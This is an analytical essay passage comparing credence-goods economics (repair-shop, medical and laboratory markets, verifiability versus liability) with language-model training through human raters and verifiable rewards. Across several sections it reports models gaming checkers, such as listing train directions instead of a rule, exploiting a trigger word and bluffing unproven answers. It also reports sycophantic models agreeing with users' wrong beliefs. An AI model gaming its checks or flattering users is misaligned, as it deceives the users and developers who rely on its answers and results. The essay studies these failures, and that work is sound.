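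A language model's customer sees the model's answer but pays for the number of tokens that the provider reports. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco et al., 2025) treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf and knows more about what was done. The provider can generate "deposit" as one token, report it as two and charge twice as much for it. The answer is the same either way, so the customer can't detect the overcharge by reading it more carefully.

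If the provider also has to disclose the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next token, a customer can reject a division of the text that the model would hardly ever have produced. Velasco and colleagues show that this makes cheating harder but doesn't remove the incentive. The provider can't expect to find the longest plausible division in a reasonable amount of computing time, but the researchers' shortcut method finds plausible-looking divisions that are long enough to give the provider a significant gain in many cases.

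They propose charging by the character instead. If every character costs the same, this is the only pricing scheme that gives the provider no reason to misreport how the text was divided into tokens. Providers could keep their average profit margin. For example, if tokens cost \$10 per million and average four characters each, a price of \$2.50 per million characters brings in the same revenue on typical text. Customers can count the characters in the text they receive, but not those in hidden reasoning that the provider bills for.

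Charging by the character stops the provider from billing for tokens it never generated, but as long as each character sells for more than it costs to produce, a three-page answer to the tenant is still more profitable than three sentences. Stopping overcharging can thus lead to overtreatment instead, as in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model. A flat subscription has the opposite effect, much like the fixed fee per patient under capitation, because every additional page costs the provider money and brings in no revenue.

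Misreporting tokens does not depend on preference training. The provider would misreport them after the model had finished writing, and could do so even if the model had never been trained on human ratings. Velasco and colleagues demonstrate an incentive and a method for misreporting, but do not accuse any company of it. Preference training can contribute to needless length, because a biased reward model encourages long answers. A provider that charges by the token profits from those answers, even if nobody trained the model to increase charges.

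## Raters who know something: expertise, self-diagnosis and sycophancy

If raters accept wrong answers because they don't know the subject, the obvious remedy is to hire raters who do. A housing lawyer would notice that an answer to the tenant relies on the wrong statute. But lawyers are expensive, and many raters know a little about a subject but not enough to judge answers about it, like a car owner who has read a web page about stalling engines.

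Customers who know a lot seem to get better treatment. Jost, Reik and Ressi (2021), in *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market*, cite a study of a Swiss canton where doctors and their families had significantly fewer operations than the average resident. Taxi drivers in Athens also took shorter detours with passengers who seemed to know the city. A little knowledge helps less reliably and can even leave the customer worse off.

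### Hints and informed customers in theory

In Jost and colleagues' model, some customers know exactly which service they need and the others know nothing about which one they need. A single seller serves both groups from one price list. Customers can verify which service they received, but the seller isn't liable if it fails to solve their problem. Under these conditions, informing more customers can make the market worse.

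In the laboratory market, for example, a single seller charged uninformed customers 6 for the cheap service and 10 for the expensive one. If half of the customers know what they need, those who know their problem is serious stay at home, because they would have to pay 10 for something worth 10 to them. The seller could win them back with prices of 4 and 8, but it would then earn 2 instead of 3, averaged over all customers. It therefore keeps the old prices, and a quarter of all customers forgo a repair that costs the seller 6 and is worth 10 to them. Jost and colleagues find that this harm disappears if the seller is liable.

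Hyndman and Ozerturk (2011), in *Consumer information in a market for expert services*, consider a market where some customers receive a signal before the visit that their problem is probably minor (a good signal) or probably serious (a bad one). The seller is liable but can overcharge because customers can't verify the service.

A customer will put up with some cheating as long as an expensive recommendation is right often enough. Let $h$ be the customer's own estimate of the probability that the problem is serious, $p$ the price of the expensive service, and $v_s$ and $v_m$ the value of solving a serious and a minor problem. If the seller calls a share $\beta$ of minor problems serious, accepting the recommendation pays on average when $h(v_s - p) + (1-h)\beta(v_m - p) \ge 0$, or

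$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{v_s - p}{p - v_m}$$

Suppose solving a serious problem is worth 12 to a customer, solving a minor one is worth 3, and the price is 10. With no signal and $h$ at 0.5, this customer tolerates false alarms on 29% of minor problems. That limit rises to 43% if a bad signal raises $h$ to 0.6, and falls to 19% if a good signal lowers it to 0.4. A seller who can see the signals cheats each group up to its limit, so customers with bad signals are cheated most often.

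Cheating also requires a gap between the price and what the customer would pay. *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services* (Hyndman and Ozerturk, 2008), an earlier version of the model, assumes that all customers with signals value the serious repair equally. The seller charges exactly that value, which reduces every customer's tolerance for cheating to zero, so the seller is honest whatever the signal. In the 2011 version, customers value the repair differently, and the seller cheats only those with a high willingness to pay, and only if enough others have a low one.

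*Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services* (Schneider, Meub and Bizer, 2016) studied a similar market in the laboratory, with overtreatment in place of overcharging. Sellers cheated buyers who had bad signals most often and buyers who had good signals least often. Total welfare still rose, because buyers without signals often refused expensive services that they needed, and a bad signal made them more willing to accept. The gains went to the sellers and to buyers with good signals. Hiding the signals from the sellers did not change how often they cheated, although it should have.

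Customers may also be able to check a recommendation after hearing it. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, finds that they gain most when checking is moderately expensive. They can credibly refuse to investigate an overpriced repair, so the seller has to lower the price enough to make checking worthwhile. If checking costs nothing, they lose this bargaining power, and the seller captures the whole gain from an efficient market. Raters don't bargain over the price of an answer, so easier checking should help them.

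### A guess at the repair shop

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) asked whether a guess from the internet helps a real customer. They bought twelve identical, working laptops and pulled the memory modules slightly out of their slots, which makes a laptop beep and show a black screen. Web pages that explain the beeps suggest a memory problem first and a main board problem second. A technician who opens the laptop sees the loose modules immediately and only has to push them back in.

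Between November 2015 and July 2016, the researchers emailed 119 repair shops in five German cities. Some emails included a guess about what was wrong with the laptop, and others asked the shop to get in touch before exceeding a price limit of €50 or €200, roughly the cost of a repair if the memory or the main board were at fault. The people who dropped off the laptops did not know which email the shop had received.

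| What the email added | Average repair price |
|---|---|
| nothing | €38.21 |
| a correct guess: the memory | €44.85 |
| a limit of €50 | €47.09 |
| a wrong guess: the main board | €84.50 |
| a limit of €200 | €86.86 |

Guessing correctly did not lower the price customers paid, and the small increase in the average could be due to chance. Guessing wrong more than doubled the average price, but one shop's €450 bill accounted for much of that increase. Without that bill, the average was €67.10, still 76% more than when customers offered no guess.

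Extra work doesn't explain the increase. In a later survey of 30 repair shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 thought a wrong guess probably or certainly would not lengthen the repair. After a wrong guess or a high limit, 22% of shops claimed to have done something unrelated to the loose modules, compared with 7% in the other groups. Kerschbamer and colleagues suspect the correct guess failed because it was too vague. A shop could agree that the memory was at fault and then claim that a module needed replacing. Shops also did not treat the low limit as binding, since about a third of those that received it charged more than €50.

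Customers can't tell in advance whether their guess is correct. If a correct guess saves nothing and a wrong one is expensive, they should keep their guess to themselves, at least when any technician could find the fault. A good guess might save the shop some time on a harder fault.

Online ratings were more useful, even though reviewers can't see whether a repair was necessary and their star ratings depended most on unfriendly staff and failed repairs. In spring 2017, the researchers took laptops with the same fault to the 58 repair shops in Berlin that had at least three reviews, this time without offering a guess. Shops rated below the median charged €59.52 on average, and those rated above it charged €43.48, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

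Some ratings were misleading. The review site Yelp uses software to pick out reviews it considers reliable, and it recommended only 23% of the reviews of these shops. Positive reviews that Yelp recommended were associated with lower prices. Positive reviews that it did not recommend were associated with higher prices, as one would expect if some shops had written or ordered them. These findings are correlations, because the researchers could not assign ratings to shops at random. A developer should be even more careful about inferring accuracy from friendliness, because training can make a model friendlier without making it more accurate.

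### When the model agrees with a wrong guess

Suppose the tenant writes, "I'm fairly sure the landlord has to return my deposit," and is wrong. A sycophantic model, one that agrees with or flatters people at the expense of accuracy, confirms this belief. The tenant's mistake then affects the answer, just as the customer's mistake affects the service at the repair shop.

But the resemblance is limited. Shops repaired practically every laptop whatever the customer had guessed, so a wrong guess changed the bill but not the repair, whereas sycophancy changes the answer itself. A shop also gains only from guesses that justify a higher price, while a model that has learned to agree will confirm correct beliefs as readily as wrong ones. If users are right 60% of the time, a model that always agrees with them is also right 60% of the time. Its answers don't harm the users who were right, but they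 give nobody a reason to be more confident.

A hired rater may not share the tenant's hopes or mistaken belief about the deposit, and may then prefer the answer that corrects the tenant. To a rater who does share the belief, the correct answer looks wrong. Half-knowledge is in one respect more dangerous than ignorance, because a good argument can persuade a rater who has no opinion about deposits.

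*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often apologized when users questioned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

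To find out whether human preferences were responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature mattered to raters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, but raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. When the researchers optimized answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

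On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

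Before the release, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts suggest that experienced raters can notice problems that ordinary users miss. The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

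### How much of the agreement comes from raters

Raters can have good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with the user, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished between valid and invalid beliefs. They used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The gap was slightly smaller in votes from Chatbot Arena and close to zero in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

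The preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Chatbot Arena was an exception. When users expressed invalid moral or interpersonal views, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Arena but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the task. Arena users vote for the answer they like, while Community Alignment asks annotators for judgments in a study of diverse values.

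Optimization could greatly amplify even a modest preference. If answers differed only in how agreeable they were, the 35.5-to-24.9 split would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35 in the idealized formula with $\beta = 0.1$. Shapira and colleagues propose countering this with a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training. But penalizing all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming correct beliefs, so someone still has to know which beliefs are false.

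Real training runs show much smaller effects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy across the training stages of three open models with 3–8 billion parameters. After training by imitation, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came after a further stage with verifiable rewards, which took the rate at which OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions from 82% to 94%.

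These results count against the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in such models. Preference training could still contribute indirectly, because developers often train models to imitate answers from other models, which may have learned to please raters. The three models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, so Yang and colleagues' results may not apply to a reward built from the votes of ChatGPT's users.

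Some of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from is a matter of measurement. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model can keep its answer either because it gives the user's claim little weight or because it was very sure to begin with. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's lead, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier its own answer is than the one the user suggests. They then calculated how much of it the suggestion removed:

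$$\text{push} = \text{lead before the suggestion} - \text{lead after the suggestion}$$

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. After a push of 2, a model with a lead of 3 keeps its answer and one with a lead of 1 changes it, although both gave the suggestion the same weight.

With this measure, Yao and colleagues found two separate behaviors. Every model they tested before post-training already deferred to claims in the question, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's. Post-training largely produced the second behavior, giving in to a bare objection such as "Are you sure?" When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence. Yang and colleagues, by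 contrast, found that models gave in less often after imitation training than before it. They used a series of increasingly elaborate objections, including arguments and citations, so the two studies may not have measured the same behavior.

Users might reward a model's agreement even if training is not the main source of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 participants one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, two to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no added instructions. In a separate test with users who insisted on wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60% and the most agreeable one 9%.

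Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, yet the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly. A developer who trained on such ratings would favor the less accurate versions. But participants did not prefer the agreeable versions to the uninstructed one. They also were not rating the answers from the accuracy test. Some may have objected to the accuracy-first version's manner, so a version that corrected people more tactfully might have scored better.

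### What experts add, and where they fail

Developers often judge raters by how much they agree with each other, which can make experts look worse than they are. In the constructed example, a lay rater chose the correct answer about the deposit 44% of the time. A lawyer who spots the error 90% of the time, and otherwise shares the lay rater's taste for polish, would be right 92% of the time. Two lawyers would agree with each other in 85% of cases. But two lay raters would agree in 51% and a lawyer and a lay rater in only 45%, so a lawyer in a mostly lay group would have a lower agreement rate than the lay raters.

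Now suppose that the lay raters never notice the error and choose the polished answer 95% of the time. They agree with each other in about 90% of cases, more than the lawyers do, but are right in only 5%. So a comparison of lay and expert ratings needs an independent check of which answers are correct. Wen and colleagues had such a check for programs, and found that students who knew how to program still accepted many wrong ones. Some training in a subject does not make up for having only ten minutes to check an answer, although a critic model might help raters use that time better.

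Experts with more time make mistakes too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six sets of physics problems used to test language models. They traced 63% of the error cases they audited to mistakes in the problems or their reference solutions. In many cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong. On two of the six sets, most of the errors came from grading.

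An expert's label is therefore evidence about true quality, but that evidence weakens as models approach the expert's own level. If a developer trains on a wrong reference solution, the model loses reward for being right. The physicists could rework a problem to settle who was wrong, but when two lawyers disagree about how a court would treat the tenant's deposit, there may be no solution to recheck.

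### Making sure that raters try

A lawyer who knows the subject may still skim both answers and pick one. The developer who pays for the comparison cannot tell a careless choice from a careful one, and so is buying a credence good. Unlike the model, the rater also has the ordinary economic motive for undertreatment, because careful reading takes time.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this as a principal–agent problem. In one version of their model, the rater chooses an effort level $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The rater judges the answers attentively with probability $\theta$ and otherwise picks one at random. The developer can't infer the rater's effort from the finished model, because training mixes this rater's choices with data from many other sources. Raters can also disagree for legitimate reasons, so an unusual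 choice doesn't prove carelessness.

The remedy is to hide golden questions, comparisons with a known answer, among the ordinary ones. Raters receive a basic wage and earn a bonus if they do well enough on these questions. If a share $q$ of attentive raters would choose the known answer, then

$$\text{chance of matching the known answer} = \theta q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)$$

This is why golden questions need answers that are as certain as possible. With $q$ at 0.95, a fully attentive rater matches 19 of 20 known answers on average, while one who pays attention half the time matches 14.5. With $q$ at 0.6, the averages are 12 and 11, so the less attentive rater can easily score higher by luck. The golden questions should also look like ordinary comparisons, or raters could recognize them and try only on those.

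Even with good questions, some diligent raters will miss the bonus through bad luck. The bonus motivates raters only if slightly less effort noticeably reduces their chance of earning it, so the pass mark has to be close to a diligent rater's expected score. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the test result can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions, and that in some cases no contract that induces the desired effort does better. At this rate, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the variance by a little more than half. In an ordinary statistical test, where nobody adjusts their effort to the pass mark, errors can fall exponentially with $n$.

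In an experiment on the recruitment site Prolific, golden questions, which have known answers, were better at revealing how raters behaved than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular response. The researchers had used a reward model to help choose the questions. If the reward model has learned that raters like polish, some of the known answers may be merely polished, and the bonus will go to raters who prefer polish.

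Golden questions also measure attention better than expertise. The comparisons with the most certain answers tend to be the easy ones, which an attentive rater can get right without knowing any housing law. To test for legal knowledge, a developer needs harder questions, and experts may have answered some of those wrongly. If one known answer in ten is wrong, a lawyer who would otherwise match 95% of them matches only 86%, and may lose the bonus because some of the lawyer's correct answers were marked wrong.

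## Verifiability and liability: checking the work or checking the result

A buyer who can't judge what a car needs might still be able to check which repair the garage made (verifiability) or hold the garage responsible for returning a car that runs (liability). In theory, either protection is enough to keep sellers honest. In 2011, Dulleck and colleagues published the first large experiment to test this and found that only liability worked.

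They recruited 936 students for 16 versions of the market, covering every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. The students played in groups of eight, four as buyers and four as sellers, for 16 rounds. The costs and values were the same as in the laboratory market described earlier, except that sellers who did not trade in a round also received 1.6.

In the four basic versions, the software paired each buyer with a random, anonymous seller in every round. Without protection, theory predicts no trade, because buyers would pay at most 3. At that price a seller earns 1, less than the 1.6 for doing nothing. With verifiability, theory predicts that sellers will charge equal markups, at prices of 6 and 10. With liability, it predicts that they will charge everybody 8. In both cases, every buyer should trade and get the right service.

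| Protection | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Serious problems undertreated | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 7.08 |
| verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 6.44 |
| liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 7.77 |
| both | 82% | 81% | impossible | 7.46 |

Efficiency is the share of the possible gain that the market achieved. It is 0% if nobody trades and 100% if every buyer gets the service they need.

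The unprotected market did better than predicted because some sellers were honest even when nothing forced them to be. 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right service in all 16 rounds. Verifiability lowered the average price but did not clearly improve the market, since the small differences in trade, efficiency and undertreatment could be due to chance.

This failure occurred partly because sellers posted equal markups only about 4% of the time. They most often posted prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gain equally if the seller were honest. But these prices leave a markup of 4 on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one, so the seller earns more by cheating. A buyer who worked this out would expect to lose money, since $0.5 \times 10 - 6 = -1$. Many buyers accepted such prices anyway, and without liability they averaged about 1 per round, less than they would have got by staying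 out. Buyers did react to bad experiences, with 57% trading again in the next round after a successful service, compared with 32% after an undertreatment.

Sellers who posted equal markups still performed the expensive service on 40% of minor problems. Dulleck and colleagues attributed this to sellers who care how their earnings compare with the buyer's. They wrote that verifiability "is practically of no help" and took back the advice, which two of them had discussed in 2006, to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk.

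Liability worked almost exactly as predicted. Sellers still overcharged on 75% of minor problems, but this cost buyers little because the two prices were usually close together. The experiment could not test enforcement because the software made it impossible for sellers to undertreat. The result therefore shows how people trade once undertreatment has been prevented, which a law would first have to do.

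### Reputation and competition

The other twelve versions kept the same four rules but changed the market. With reputation, buyers could recognize a seller and look up their own past dealings with that seller, but not other buyers' experiences. With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose one, and a single seller could serve every buyer.

| Efficiency | Basic market | Reputation | Competition | Both |
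|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither protection | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Competition brought more buyers into every market and cut the average price by about two units, but it did not make sellers more honest. In the unprotected market, the share of buyers who traded rose from 45% to 73%, while the share of serious problems that were undertreated rose from 53% to 73%. Under liability, where buyers faced little risk, competition mainly shifted earnings from sellers to buyers. Buyers' average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56, while sellers' fell from 3.44 to 1.23, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market.

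Reputation had a clear effect on trade only in the unprotected market. Overcharging there fell from 88% to 62% and trade rose to 63%. But sellers undertreated just as often, and only they benefited from the extra trade. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that buyers became too trusting. Earlier experiments with experience goods found much larger effects of reputation, possibly because buyers of those goods always notice when a seller cheats. In this market, a seller who always performs the cheap service satisfies every buyer with a minor problem, and those buyers come back.

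Adding competition and reputation to verifiability raised efficiency from 16% to 46% and reduced undertreatment from 60% to 36%. Liability alone was still far more effective.

### Why liability is hard to apply outside the laboratory

In the experiment, the right service always solved the problem, and everyone knew at once whether it had. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that this is rarely true. Some diseases have no sufficient treatment, and others only sometimes respond to the right one, so a patient who stays ill hasn't necessarily had a negligent doctor. Patients may also know that a treatment failed but be unable to prove it, since a court can't easily establish, for example, whether someone is still in pain.

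Failures can also appear late. A car may run well when the owner collects it and show the same fault a few weeks later. A longer guarantee would cover this, but the longer it lasts, the more likely the car is to break down from an unrelated fault, and the less incentive the owner has to look after it. If the garage and the owner then disagree about the cause, someone still has to judge the repair itself.

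Liability can even encourage overtreatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. In the laboratory, sellers always knew what was wrong, but a doctor who doesn't know, and whose patients can sue for undertreatment, has a reason to overtreat.

The case of the tenant's deposit has most of these difficulties. Suppose a developer rewarded the model whenever a tenant who followed its advice got the money back. The outcome might take months. A tenant with a good case could draw an unsympathetic judge, and a landlord in the right might pay to avoid the dispute. The tenant may also have asked a lawyer in the meantime. And if the law is on the landlord's side, a correct answer won't recover the deposit, so the model would lose reward for telling the truth.

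### Rewarding visible work

The closest counterpart of verifiability in training is a reward for showing the work. The model might earn it for citing sources, for writing out its reasoning, or for each correct step.

A rater can look up a cited statute and confirm that it exists and contains the quoted sentence, which protects against invented sources. But it takes legal knowledge to see that a different statute decides the case. Written reasoning also may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that let overseers rely on a model's visible reasoning and actions are weakening.

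Step rewards go further than either, because they score each step of the work and so show the model which one was wrong. They work well if the checker can tell good steps from bad ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) set up such a case by having 4-billion-parameter models explain decisions made under rules that a computer can execute, so a program could check the reasons as well as the decision. Rewarding only the decision stopped being useful after a few training steps, because once nearly every answer contains the right decision, that reward no longer distinguishes good reasons from bad ones.

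Usually no program can check the reasoning behind an answer, so developers use a process reward model, a language model trained to score individual steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, and those on process reward models are discouraging. In one, rephrasing a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained in training, so the scorer had been rewarding wording as well as logic. In another, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained for high step scores. A safer arrangement checked the final answer first and used the step scorer only when every attempt at a problem had failed.

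### Rewarding checked results

Liability resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model earns its reward by passing tests, matching an answer key or writing a proof that proof-checking software such as Lean accepts. The name can confuse readers of the economic literature, because "verifiable" here refers to the result rather than the work.

In the common version of the method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with its group:

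$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight programs pass their tests, each passing program gets $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.7$ and each failing one gets about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that question. If a third program passes although it is wrong, all three get about 1.3, and training reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the two correct ones.

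Such errors need not ruin training. If $f$ is the false positive rate and $m$ is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, a correct answer earns $1 - m$ on average and a wrong one earns $f$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - f - m$$

If the errors are random, theory predicts that the model will learn more slowly as $J$ shrinks, learn nothing when it is zero, and get worse when it is negative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving $J$ at 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, so the theory is a rough guide.

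This tolerance removes one of the obstacles to liability. If tenants win 70% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice, a single result proves little in court. For training, though, $J$ would be $1 - 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.3$, and the difference would show over many thousands of cases. The developer would still have to wait months for the results and rule out that some tenants won for reasons the model could exploit. For example, if landlords tend to give in to threatening letters whatever the law is, the model would learn to write them.

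Reinforcement learning has been very successful where a program can check the result within seconds. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and two results from 2026, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Human raters could not have supplied the reward for work like this, since very few people could tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one.

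### When the test is incomplete

A test suite checks a program on only some of its possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates fell by up to 19–29% when researchers gave a well-known set of coding problems 80 times as many tests. They also report that an automated attacker, working on a benchmark of real software repairs, found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks it tried. In both cases, the buyer's guarantee covers only the faults somebody thought to list.

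*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows how models can pass a check without doing the task. Each puzzle describes a few trains, some heading east and some west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly. Instead of finding a rule, some models listed each train's direction, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". The list passes the check but can't classify a new train.

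To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained on checked results, produced such lists, while the tested models without that training never did. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These models differ in many other ways, but Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly passed without finding the rule, while the gap between passing and finding the rule stayed close to zero for the copy trained with the stricter one. This comparison is the clearest evidence that the incomplete checker caused the behavior, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

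Software that checks formal proofs accepts no faulty step, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the intended problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. An audit of five benchmarks for formal proof found 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some of the statements were empty, and others were impossible to prove.

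Sometimes the developer can check only one of the possible answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies such a reward for judging programs. A model that calls a program wrong has to supply an input on which the program fails, while a model that calls it correct is rewarded without proof, even if the program is faulty. Suppose the reward is 1 for either answer, and a search for a counterexample in a faulty program succeeds 30% of the time. An honest search then earns 0.3 on average, while a bluff earns 1. To make the search worthwhile, the developer would have to lower the reward for an unproven "correct" below 0.3, which would under-reward the model when programs really are correct.

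*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that reward can rise while correctness falls if accepted errors increase faster than correct answers decrease. For example, a model that is right 50% of the time and gets wrong answers past the checker another 10% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6. If those rates later change to 45% and 30%, its average reward rises to 0.75 even though it is right less often.

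Yet incomplete tests often do little harm. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests rewarded a lot of wrong code without making the model worse on new tasks. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common even when training ran twice as long. Gupta and Joshi offer a persuasive explanation for the difference, which is that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. Zhang's tests had different gaps, so a mistake that passed on one task did not help on the next, whereas a list of train names works on every puzzle.

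In an experiment with arithmetic problems, researchers made a checker accept any wrong answer that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. So a developer who measures only a checker's overall error rate could reject a harmless checker and keep one that severely reduces the model's accuracy.

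The direction of a checker's errors also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with error when checkers were too generous as when they were too strict. Excessive strictness also does harm, as the model that stopped naming state capitals showed, but rejecting a correct answer doesn't teach the model to exploit the checker.

Developers can find some of the flaws in weak tests before training. Zhang sampled answers from the untrained model and looked for programs that passed the weak tests but failed stronger ones. This audit took little compute and predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code (a correlation of 0.80). It requires stronger tests for comparison, which exist for short programs but not for legal advice.

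### Work that no test covers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents had written. When the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

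We would expect this if training works best where results are easy to check, but it is not proof. Open-ended tasks are also longer and vaguer, and may be harder to learn under any reward. Some easily checked tasks also remain difficult. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96–98% of such simple questions correctly on a single try, but got all four variants of a question right only 86% of the time on average.

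Developers extend checkable rewards to open-ended work by writing rubrics, lists of criteria such as "mentions the deadline for a claim", and having a language model check each answer against them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge with a panel of stronger ones. With a weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. A judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time reduced the problem but did not end it.

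Even a perfect judge would be limited by the rubric. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with a strong judge met more of the rubric's criteria, yet judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the prompts. Whoever writes the rubric must know what a good answer to the tenant contains, so using a rubric shifts the need for expertise from the rater to the rubric's author. This can be worthwhile if one lawyer's rubric applies to thousands of answers.

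### Prediction or resemblance?

Guaranteeing the result has worked better than inspecting the work, both in the laboratory and in training. But the experiment gave little reason to expect this in training, because inspection fails there for a different reason. Verifiability failed with the students because sellers posted prices that made cheating profitable, and because some sellers mistreated buyers even when they gained nothing by it. A language model doesn't post prices, and citations and step scores fail when it learns to produce citations and steps that a poor judge will accept.

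The success of liability carries over to training more directly, but mostly as a matter of logic. If wrong answers can't earn a reward, training won't favor them, just as sellers couldn't undertreat when the software blocked it. The experiment added evidence about people, such as how many buyers would trade and what they would pay, which has no counterpart in training. It also had no equivalent of an incomplete test, because no student could discover a botched repair that would pass as a good one.

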